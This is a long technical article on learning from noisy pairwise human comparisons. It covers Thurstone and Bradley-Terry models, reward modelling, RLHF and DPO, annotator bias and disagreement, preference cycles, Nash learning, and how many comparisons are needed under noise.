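# Learning from noisy and adversarial pairwise human comparisons

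## What can pairwise comparisons tell a learning system?

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two items and says which is better. Psychologists and statisticians have long used such comparisons to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the quality of handwriting. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main fields of application. Developers of language models now use pairwise comparisons to teach chatbots which answers people prefer.

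In a typical task, a person hired as an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give two examples in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, from a dataset they collected. The first prompt asks for some common data structures. One answer describes arrays, linked lists and stacks, and the other is the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The second prompt asks what people mean by the "nuclear family", and both answers are accurate, though one is more formal and informative. Each pair yields one bit, which records only which answer was picked. When Whitfill and Slocum asked how much the better answer was worth in money, the value was 6.34 for the first pair and 0.13 for the second.

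### Comparing and rating

A rating between 0 and 100 seems to hold far more information than the one bit in a comparison, and two ratings can be converted into a comparison by checking which is higher. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether ratings therefore do at least as well as comparisons. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person to rate the items or compare them in pairs, then converted the ratings into comparisons.

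| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
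| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate and faster every time. The size of the advantage varies a lot, however, and the task most like judging a chatbot's answers, rating taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, shows a gap of only two points. (Taglines and search results have no true answer, so "error" there means disagreement between people.)

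Comparing may also measure something slightly different from rating. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, sometimes one at a time and sometimes side by side, and the two sets of scores were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they can see the rival answer. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a choice alone leaves out how strong the preference is and the reasons for it.

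### From answers to scores

People do not always give the same answer about the same pair, so the basic quantity is the comparison probability M(i,j), the chance that a person prefers item i to item j. With ties excluded, M(i,j) + M(j,i) = 1. This probability can describe one person answering repeatedly or a person drawn at random from a group, and most models use the same formula for both.

To get from these probabilities to a measurement, one assumes that each item i has a latent score $w_i$, a number nobody observes but which the answers reflect. The oldest model of this kind comes from a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone proposed that an item makes an impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that a person prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version the impressions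 of every item follow a normal curve, all with the same spread, and the impression of one item does not affect that of the other. Taking the common spread as the unit,

$$M(i,j) = \Phi\left(\frac{w_i - w_j}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. (Later writers usually absorb the √2 into the unit.) Thurstone knew that the independence was an idealisation: a judge in a generous mood may think better of both specimens at once. He also thought that pooling many judges was safe only if prejudice did not split the group.

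Machine learning mostly uses the logistic curve instead. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 article in *Biometrika* for the method. The Bradley-Terry model is

$$M(i,j) = \sigma(w_i - w_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_i - w_j)}}.$$

When two items' scores differ by 1, people pick the better one about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. The difference is the logarithm of the odds, ln(M/(1−M)). Differences add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The model can therefore predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared, which is very useful when there is little data, but the prediction will be wrong if people's choices don't follow the model.

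The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no answer, and the zero point is arbitrary. The comparisons must also link all the items, directly or through intermediates, because two groups that nobody compares with each other have no common zero point.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the justifications for the logistic curve and adds its own, that under plausible constraints this is the simplest model by an explicit measure of simplicity. But simplicity is little evidence of how annotators actually err. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states the model's assumption that the perceived difference in quality is random and follows a logistic distribution centred on the difference between the two scores, with a scale of exactly one.

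It is possible to rank items without any curve. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, use the Borda score, the chance that an item beats another drawn at random from the rest:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} M(i,j).$$

For three items with latent scores 2, 1 and 0 under Bradley-Terry, the Borda scores are about 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19. The two sets of scores rank the items in the same order, as they also do under Thurstone's model. But Borda scores exist even when latent scores don't. An item's Borda score depends on which other items are in the set, so it changes when items are added or removed.

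Strong stochastic transitivity is a middle ground between assuming a fixed curve and assuming nothing. It requires that if i beats j more often than not, then i does at least as well as j against every third item k, that is, M(i,k) ≥ M(j,k). Bradley-Terry and Thurstone both satisfy this, and so do many patterns that neither can reproduce. For example, suppose the better item wins 90% of the time in every pair. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that A beats C about 99% of the time, and any other strictly increasing curve would also put that figure above 90%. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give further examples that the classical models fit poorly. They also prove that the best possible estimator in the wider class learns the probabilities at the same rate as in the classical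 models, although that estimator is hard to compute.

*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that if a model gives up transitivity altogether and lets every pair have its own free probability, the data give no basis for guessing the result for a pair that nobody compared. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) proposes a model that keeps some structure but still allows majority preferences to run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

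### Order and distance

Annotators' errors are useful because how often people choose the lower-scoring item shows how close the two items are. If annotators never made a mistake, items with scores 0, 1 and 2 would produce the same answers as items with scores 0, 1 and 200, however many comparisons were collected. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of ambiguity for systems that take a series of decisions. Noiseless comparisons between courses of action reveal only their order. If the probability of choosing one option over another is instead a logistic function of the difference in their total reward (Boltzmann noise), the comparisons also reveal distances.

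Turning a frequency into a distance requires the curve, though, and the choice of curve matters most for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. If one pair splits 73 to 27 and another splits 99 to 1, the second gap is 4.6 times the first on the logistic curve and 3.8 times on the normal curve. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) measured the resulting error in simulations. With normal noise, or with logistic noise of a different spread, a Bradley-Terry fit's estimate of one item's score was off by more than 0.16 on average, while a method that assumed no particular curve had almost no bias. When the noise was standard logistic, Bradley-Terry was usually the less biased of the two.

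Fitted scores can be defined even when no set of scores matches every pair exactly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, defines them as a projection, meaning the scores whose differences come closest, in squared error, to the actual log-odds of all the pairs. In the example where the better item always wins 90% of the time, this gives fitted probabilities of 81%, 81% and 95%, which preserve the order of the items but all differ from the true 90%.

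*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) gives conditions under which distances can be recovered even when the curve is unknown. There must be at least three possible responses and enough variety among the pairs. The distance from A to C must equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, and an unevenly stretched scale would violate this. The overall unit remains undetermined. The result also requires the strong assumption that the same curve applies to all pairs.

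Two pairs of items can have the same preference frequency even when the difference in quality is larger in one pair. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagines three specimens of handwriting, A, B and C. Judgments of B are one and a half times as spread out as judgments of A, and judgments of C are one and a half times as spread out as judgments of B. He places the specimens on a scale so that 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B. The distance from B to C is then one and a half times the distance from A to B.

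Whitfill and Slocum give essentially a chatbot version of this example. Nearly everyone prefers text without an obvious spelling error to text with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley-Terry fit assigns the two improvements about the same size. How often people prefer the better text reflects how easily they notice the difference, not how much the difference is worth.

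They also prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from choices alone. Two developers might agree on the better answer to each of two prompts but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their choices produce identical data, so if two candidate models are each better on a different prompt, any algorithm picks the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the model they prefer less. The proof assumes noiseless choices, and a defender of Bradley-Terry can reply that when choices are noisy, how often one answer is chosen over another shows how strongly it is preferred. Whitfill and Slocum answer that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, so nobody observes that frequency.

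They propose asking annotators how much money an improvement is worth. In a small test where two models differed on three prompts, training on the stated amounts favoured the model the annotator preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. This is decent evidence that information about strength of preference helps, though nobody actually paid. Their other argument against Bradley-Terry is that the amounts pooled over the dataset do not follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weaker because the model restricts only the noise around each pair's gap and does not restrict how the gaps vary across pairs.

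### What the answers are for

How much of this matters depends on the goal. Picking the best item, say one slogan out of ten, requires no distances and no order among the rest, while ranking a list, such as a leaderboard of chatbots, requires the whole order. Heckel and colleagues treat these goals as two extremes of one problem, dividing a fixed set of items into groups of chosen sizes by Borda score. The questions may be fixed beforehand, or the system may choose each one based on earlier answers, which is called active ranking. Either way, the list is finite and the same pair can come up repeatedly.

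Learning a function that scores unseen items is a different task. A chatbot can write an answer that nobody has judged, and the system must still score it. It therefore learns a rule that turns the prompt and the text of an answer into a number, and each comparison also changes the scores of similar answers. The system succeeds if its scores are accurate on items it has not seen.

### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

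Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a function, called a reward model. Developers collect prompts x, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and train a network r to make the observed choices as likely as possible under Bradley-Terry. That means minimising

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the network scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one, the pair contributes 0.31 to the sum; if it scores it 1 lower, the pair contributes 1.31. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) starts from a more general loss that also accepts graded judgments and reduces to this one when annotators have only two options. In the second stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with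 a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version. The comparisons are used only in the first stage. After that, the reward model replaces the annotators, even for answers unlike any they saw. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, their comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. This is harmless because the language model also chooses among answers to one prompt at a time.

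Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It rests on a formula for the ideal outcome of the second stage. If the penalty is the usual one (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) and has weight β, the best language model π gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a constant for the prompt, which cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers. Putting this difference into the reward-model loss leaves only the language model to train:

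$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

If a model trained with DPO has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, it implies that people prefer the chosen answer 80% of the time when β = 1, but only 53% when β = 0.1. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so its assumption about noise also affects the model directly. Kallus simulated preferences using curves that departed from the logistic by varying degrees, training on 1,000 pairs and repeating the experiment 1,000 times. DPO did well when the curve was logistic and got worse as the curve departed further from it, while the best method that estimated the curve from the data outperformed DPO throughout. A trial with a small language model,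 Qwen3-0.6B, suggested the same pattern, but it had only four repetitions and used a reward model in place of human judges, and Kallus advises interpreting it qualitatively.

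## Why do people's comparisons go wrong or contradict each other?

An annotator may pick answer A over answer B one day and reverse the choice later, and two annotators may disagree about the same pair. The cause could be a misclick, two answers of nearly equal quality, a poor answer that looks good because it is long, annotators who want different things, or an annotator who lies. The cause matters because collecting more comparisons fixes only some of these problems. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of annotator disagreement, separates random from systematic variation because only systematic variation has a structure that a model can learn.

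### Slips and near-ties

The simplest model treats errors as accidental slips. Each answer is wrong with probability p, the flip rate, which is the same for every pair, and errors are independent of each other. If i is better than j, people therefore choose i with probability M(i,j) = 1 − p. Independent slips tend to cancel out when the same comparison is repeated. At p = 0.16, the majority of three answers is wrong about 7% of the time, and the majority of five about 3%.

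Annotators seldom notice their own mistakes afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, and then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate". Nobody judged a pair twice, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people err, but it suggests that annotators would catch few mistakes by reviewing their own choices.

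Near-ties need a model in which the error rate depends on the pair. In the version that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses, annotator k has a latent score $u_k(x,y)$ for answer y to prompt x. The score fluctuates as in Thurstone's model, except that the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). The difference between two such noises follows a logistic curve, so

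$$P(k \text{ picks } y \text{ over } y') = \sigma\left(\frac{u_k(x,y) - u_k(x,y')}{s}\right),$$

where s is the scale of the noise. This is Bradley-Terry for a single person. With s = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives the better answer only 52% of the choices.

Some answers are random and reflect no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an annotator who rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that a model of noisy scores treats such answers as weak preferences. In comparisons, the effect would show up on pairs with a clear favorite. If people answer a fifth of all questions by tossing a coin, a pair that would otherwise split 99 to 1 splits about 89 to 11, and a Bradley-Terry fit shrinks the estimated gap between the two scores from 4.6 to 2.1.

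### Errors that people share

If most annotators overvalue the same quality, their errors no longer cancel. One can add the bias to the model. Let $\ell_i$ be the length of answer i and b the extra credit that annotators give for length:

$$M(i,j) = \sigma\big(w_i - w_j + b(\ell_i - \ell_j)\big).$$

Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 0.5, but length adds 1 to the perceived quality of the longer one. People then choose the worse answer 62% of the time, and the majority of 101 annotators chooses it more than 99% of the time. Quality, w, cannot be separated from the effect of length, bℓ, using the choices alone. In the extreme case, called a persistent error, the same wrong answer recurs every time the pair is compared. The next section gives the resulting limits.

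Randomising the order of the items can neutralise a bias towards one position. Wu recalls an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one, though none mentioned position. A bias based on length is harder to neutralise because changing the order of the answers doesn't change their length.

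The evidence is mixed on how much annotators favour longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which longer answers are over-represented among those chosen, and evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of a choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone. *Peering Through Preferences* found no discernible difference in average length in its own data, although it describes annotators preferring an answer that made the same two points twice in different words. Some of the preference for length is surely correct, since thorough explanations take more words and users sometimes ask for detail (*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025). *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of suppressing length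 more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer.

The evidence that a confident tone misleads annotators is weaker. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark that covers assertiveness and appeals to authority as well as length, but the benchmark tests reward models, whose weaknesses may not come from their annotators.

Inconsistent annotators can also give systematically different answers from consistent ones. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study of PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results count against treating inconsistency as noise around a common average, though they don't establish which verdicts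 were right.

### Disagreement and bad faith

Two people can each answer with perfect consistency and still contradict each other, in which case testing each person twice would reveal no errors. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets and found that people disagreed about how an answer should be organised, matters of taste, and refusals. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

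Comparisons can conflict because preferences differ between people or circumstances. The model for this scores an item a as u(a,z), where z is the person or the circumstances. If 70% of people firmly prefer A to B and the rest firmly prefer B, the pooled probability of choosing A is 0.7, the same as if everyone slightly preferred A and chose it 70% of the time. More annotators give a better estimate of the 70%, but there is no single correct answer for them to converge on.

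The usual model of malice is an adversary who controls a share η of the answers or annotators and may submit whatever does the most damage. The model assumes no probabilities for these answers. A later section covers this case.

### How often annotators agree

Older agreement figures come from comparisons of weaker chatbots' responses. Wu reports that researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, a comparison dataset Anthropic released in 2022. Wu's own participants matched that dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

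Recent measurements cover more demanding material. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. *GDPval* (2025) had professionals compare a language model's work with that of a human in their occupation. *TaP* (2025) and *SocialArena* (2026) measured agreement on pairs of model outputs, with more than two answers permitted for each pair. *EMPATH* (2026) asked psychologists about transcripts from emotional-support chatbots. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to their own past questions, where one answer drew on personal information about them, and asked ten of them again three days later.

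| Source | Annotators | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 16 experts, at least 3 per pair | 5,651 | 71.4% between two; 57.8% unanimous |
| *GDPval* | At least 2 professionals per sample | Samples from 208 tasks | 70.8%, with partial credit for ties |
| *TaP* | Several, with a tie option | 300 | Nearly 80% |
| *SocialArena* | 3 per pair, four labels | Not comparable | 39.2% unanimous; 8.3% all different |
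| *EMPATH* | 2 psychologists | 17 | 47% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 people, each against themselves | 75 | 68.0% |

These percentages measure different things. Two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two equally likely labels, but only a quarter of the time when there are four. The comparisons also differ in difficulty. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question so that the pairs would be hard to judge. *GDPval* found that graders agreed most when judging the least capable models, whose work was easiest to tell from a human's. This is what one would expect if near-ties cause much of the noise.

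Cleaning the data also raises the agreement figure. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons with three to five annotators each. But they first kept only the three annotators' answers that agreed best for each comparison, and dropped comparisons where even those were far apart, so the figure describes the finished dataset and not how often annotators agree.

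The repeat test is the most informative row of the table because differences between people cannot explain its result. Participants who had first called one answer "much better" picked the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". This fits the near-tie model, but the samples are small and the difference could easily be due to chance. Changing from a preference to "about the same" also counts as inconsistency here, so fewer than 32% of the repeated judgments were full reversals.

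People can be consistent when they rate similarity. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate twice how similar two answers were, with the order reversed the second time, and reports high stability. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the harm ratings that the same person gave to differently worded versions of a request. The ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

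### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate is not an accuracy. Suppose two annotators flip independently at rate p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = (1-p)^2 + p^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If two annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, each is right about 84% of the time and wrong about 16%, not 27%. They disagree more often than either one errs because a mistake by either can cause a disagreement. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, extends this calculation to K labels, assuming errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels. With three labels, an agreement rate of 71.7% corresponds to an accuracy of 83.9%.

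Under the flip model, a system can match human annotators more often than they match each other, although people often treat the human agreement rate as a ceiling for models. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% this way. That rate implies a flip rate p of about 0.17, so a system that knew the truth for every pair would match a single annotator 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92% of the time. The two psychologists in *EMPATH* agreed on only 47% of 17 cases. No value of p gives that rate, because annotators who share one flip rate agree at least half the time in the long run, but with so few cases 47% is indistinguishable from coin tossing.

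But using one p for all pairs is a simplification that changes the answer. Suppose annotators never err on 46% of pairs and guess on the other 54%, where the options are close. They again agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54/2), but the average error is now 27%, assuming the close pairs have a right answer at all. More generally, if errors are independent and annotators are right at least half the time on every pair, 73% agreement is consistent with any average error from 16% to 27%. The 27% error rate may be less harmful in practice, because the errors fall on pairs where the choice matters least.

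When annotators share a bias, even the upper limit no longer holds. If length added 3.5 to the longer answer in the earlier example, instead of 1, annotators would agree 91% of the time and be wrong 95% of the time. The repeat test has the same problem. Consistency of 68% would translate into a flip rate of 0.20, but a person who makes the same mistake twice looks perfectly reliable.

Three annotators per pair are too few to tell these cases apart. Whatever causes the errors, the share of two-option pairs on which all three agree is always (3A − 1)/2, where A is the average rate at which two annotators agree. The unanimity figure from Lv and colleagues therefore adds almost nothing to their agreement rate. Larger panels do help. If every annotator has a 0.16 chance of choosing the wrong option on every pair, a panel of 25 splits roughly 21 to 4 each time. If some pairs are clear and people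 choose at random on the rest, some panels are unanimous and others split about evenly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 choices on each of 500 pairs, which makes this kind of analysis possible. Even then, a 13 to 12 split could mean that each person is unsure or that two groups are certain of opposite answers.

### When majorities go in a circle

Disagreement between people can produce contradictions even when each person is consistent. Suppose one voter ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

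No set of scores fits these majorities. In a Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of 0.69. If A is 0.69 above B and B is 0.69 above C, then A is 1.39 above C and should beat C 80% of the time, but A actually beats C 33% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same score and wrongly predicts 50% for each pair. Collecting more comparisons from these voters doesn't correct the error.

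The harm is easier to see when the three groups in that example differ in size. Suppose 40% of people rank A, B, C; 35% rank B, C, A; and 25% rank C, A, B. The majority preferences still form a cycle, with 65% preferring A to B, 75% preferring B to C, and 60% preferring C to A. The Borda scores are 0.525 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.425 for C. A single-score fit ranks B first, even though 65% of people prefer A to B.

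### What one score makes of a mixed population

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled answers ranks the items by Borda score. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the answers but is not visible to the learning system, including who the annotator is, what instructions they had and what mood they were in.

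The reason is short. If comparisons cover all pairs equally often, then at the best-fitting scores $\hat u$ every item's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} M(a,b).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score times a constant. A higher score on the left means more predicted wins, so the item with the higher fitted score must also have the higher Borda score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.)

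The theorem assumes unlimited data and a score for each item that can be set independently of the others. Chatbot preference datasets usually have one pair per prompt, and the reward model is a network that gives similar answers similar scores. A real reward model may therefore depart from the Borda ranking, which holds in the ideal case.

Hidden context does little harm to the ranking when it adds the same kind of noise to every item. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order then matches the order of average utility, under mild conditions on the noise. The ranking can go wrong when hidden context affects some items more than others. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admission and asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Say 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility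 by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20. Including the information raises average utility by 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores including it lower.

No better algorithm can fix this from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic method, even with unlimited answers, gets the order of average utility wrong for some population. As in Whitfill and Slocum's proof, the comparisons don't show how much each person cares. A Borda score averages each group's percentile ranking of an item, so extreme feelings have little effect on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this fails the low-income students but also stops a few people with extreme preferences from dictating the result.

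They also ran an experiment on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often a model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness half, 3.7% after the harmlessness half, and 25.1% after both. As a remedy, they propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Ranking answers by the average of that distribution did not help, with a rate of 30.5% or 32.1%, depending on the version. Ranking them by the low end of the distribution, which penalises answers on which the two criteria clash, cut the rate to 20.3% or 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to about 66%.

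Borda counting also gives otherwise honest annotators a reason to lie. In the example with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, B wins narrowly, but the largest group's favourite is A. If a quarter of that group falsely says that C is better than B, B's score drops to 0.50, C's rises to 0.475, and A wins with 0.525, even though the false comparison doesn't involve A.

### Preferences without scores

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a preference model instead of giving each answer a score. The model takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other, so it can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper notes that researchers have long debated whether individuals have circular preferences, but that averaging the preferences of several consistent people can produce a cycle.

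Without scores, though, there is no obvious meaning of "best". The proposal is a game between two language models, each of which tries to produce the answer that people prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls the resulting strategy a von Neumann winner. It wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the idea to image-generating diffusion models, writes out the version with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In the notation used earlier for language models, it is

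$$\max_{\pi_1}\,\min_{\pi_2}\; P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For the three equal voters and no penalty, the solution is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. With the groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the solution is to give A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. This mixture wins exactly 50% of the time against each of the three answers. It gives B least often, although the single-score fit ranked B first.

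Finding the equilibrium takes repeated training. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes the Nash-MD algorithm, which in each round blends the current model with the reference model and uses the blend to update the current one. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) says such methods must converge quickly and withstand noise, because human answers are expensive and unreliable. A general preference model does not protect against bias that annotators share, so if they favour long answers, the equilibrium will too.

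*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the chatbot with the higher average score can be the one people prefer less often, even when Bradley-Terry describes their choices perfectly. Suppose one chatbot's answers always score 1, while another's score 0 nine times out of ten and 20 otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but people prefer the first one's answers 66% of the time. Whether the second chatbot is better depends on whether the answers that score 20 are really worth that much.

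Nash learning gives up that information by design, so it solves the problem of cycles but not the Pell Grant problem. When there are only two options and 80% of users prefer not to see the Pell Grant information, the equilibrium without a penalty is never to show it.

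## How many comparisons does a ranking take when answers are noisy?

If errors are independent and each answer is flipped with known probability p, repeating a comparison can make its result as reliable as desired. The number of answers needed depends on p, on the acceptable risk of error δ, and on whether that number is fixed in advance.

### Settling one pair

The simplest rule is to ask m times and take the majority. Each answer is right with probability 1 − p, so the majority goes wrong only if the share of right answers falls at least ½ − p below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, then gives

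$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2m(1/2-p)^2} = e^{-m(1-2p)^2/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

$$m = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)^2}.$$

With δ = 0.05, this comes to 13 answers at p = 0.16, the flip rate that corresponds to 73% agreement between annotators, and 600 at p = 0.45. Calculating the majority's error directly shows that fewer are enough, five at p = 0.16 and roughly 270 at p = 0.45.

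A panel of fixed size also wastes answers, because if the first three of five annotators agree, the other two can't change the result. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, describe a test that stops once the result is clear enough. It tracks the probability *a* that item *i* is better than item *j*, starting at ½. By Bayes' rule, each answer in favour of *i* multiplies the odds *a*/(1 − *a*) by (1 − *p*)/*p*, and each answer in favour of *j* divides them by the same factor. The test ends when *a* reaches 1 − δ or falls to δ.

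At p = 0.16, each answer for a multiplies the odds that a is the better item by 5.25, so one answer raises the probability from 50% to 84%, and a second answer for a raises it to 96.5%. Keeping the chance of error below δ = 0.05 therefore means asking until one item leads by two votes. At p = 0.45 the factor is only 1.22, and the lead has to reach 15 votes.

To find the average number of answers, take the logarithm of the odds. Each answer moves it by ln((1 − p)/p), in the right direction with probability 1 − p and in the wrong direction with probability p. The average movement towards the truth is (1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p) per answer. Dividing the distance to the stopping point by this average speed gives

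$$E[\text{answers}] \le \frac{1}{1-2p}\left\lceil \frac{\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The bound is about 3 answers at p = 0.16 and 150 at p = 0.45. (The exact averages are 2.7 and 136.) Compared with the smallest panels that work, five and 270, stopping early saves about half. The drop from 600 to 150 exaggerates the benefit, because much of it is slack in Hoeffding's bound, although the saving does approach a factor of four when δ is very small and p is close to ½. In exchange, one has to wait for each answer before knowing whether to ask for another.

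Both rules depend on getting p right. If the test is set up for p = 0.16 but applied to a near-tie where the flip rate is 0.45, it stops after four answers on average, at a nominal confidence of 96.5%, and picks the wrong item 40% of the time. A majority of five answers is wrong 41% of the time on the same pair. Near-ties also take many more answers to settle reliably. The number needed grows with 1/(1 − 2p)², so halving the distance between p and ½ makes it about four times as large. The next section covers how the number of answers depends on score gaps.

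### Finding an item's place in a list

Binary search adds an item to an ordered list by comparing it with the middle item, discarding half the list and repeating. Without errors, it places an item among 1,000 others in about ten comparisons, but one early mistake sends the search permanently into the wrong half.

Repeating each comparison reduces the risk of error. For a total risk of 5% over ten steps, each step can fail at most 0.5% of the time. If each answer is wrong with probability p = 0.16, a majority vote needs 11 answers per step, or 110 in total. The sequential test stops each step once one item leads by four votes, which lowers the total to about 59 on average.

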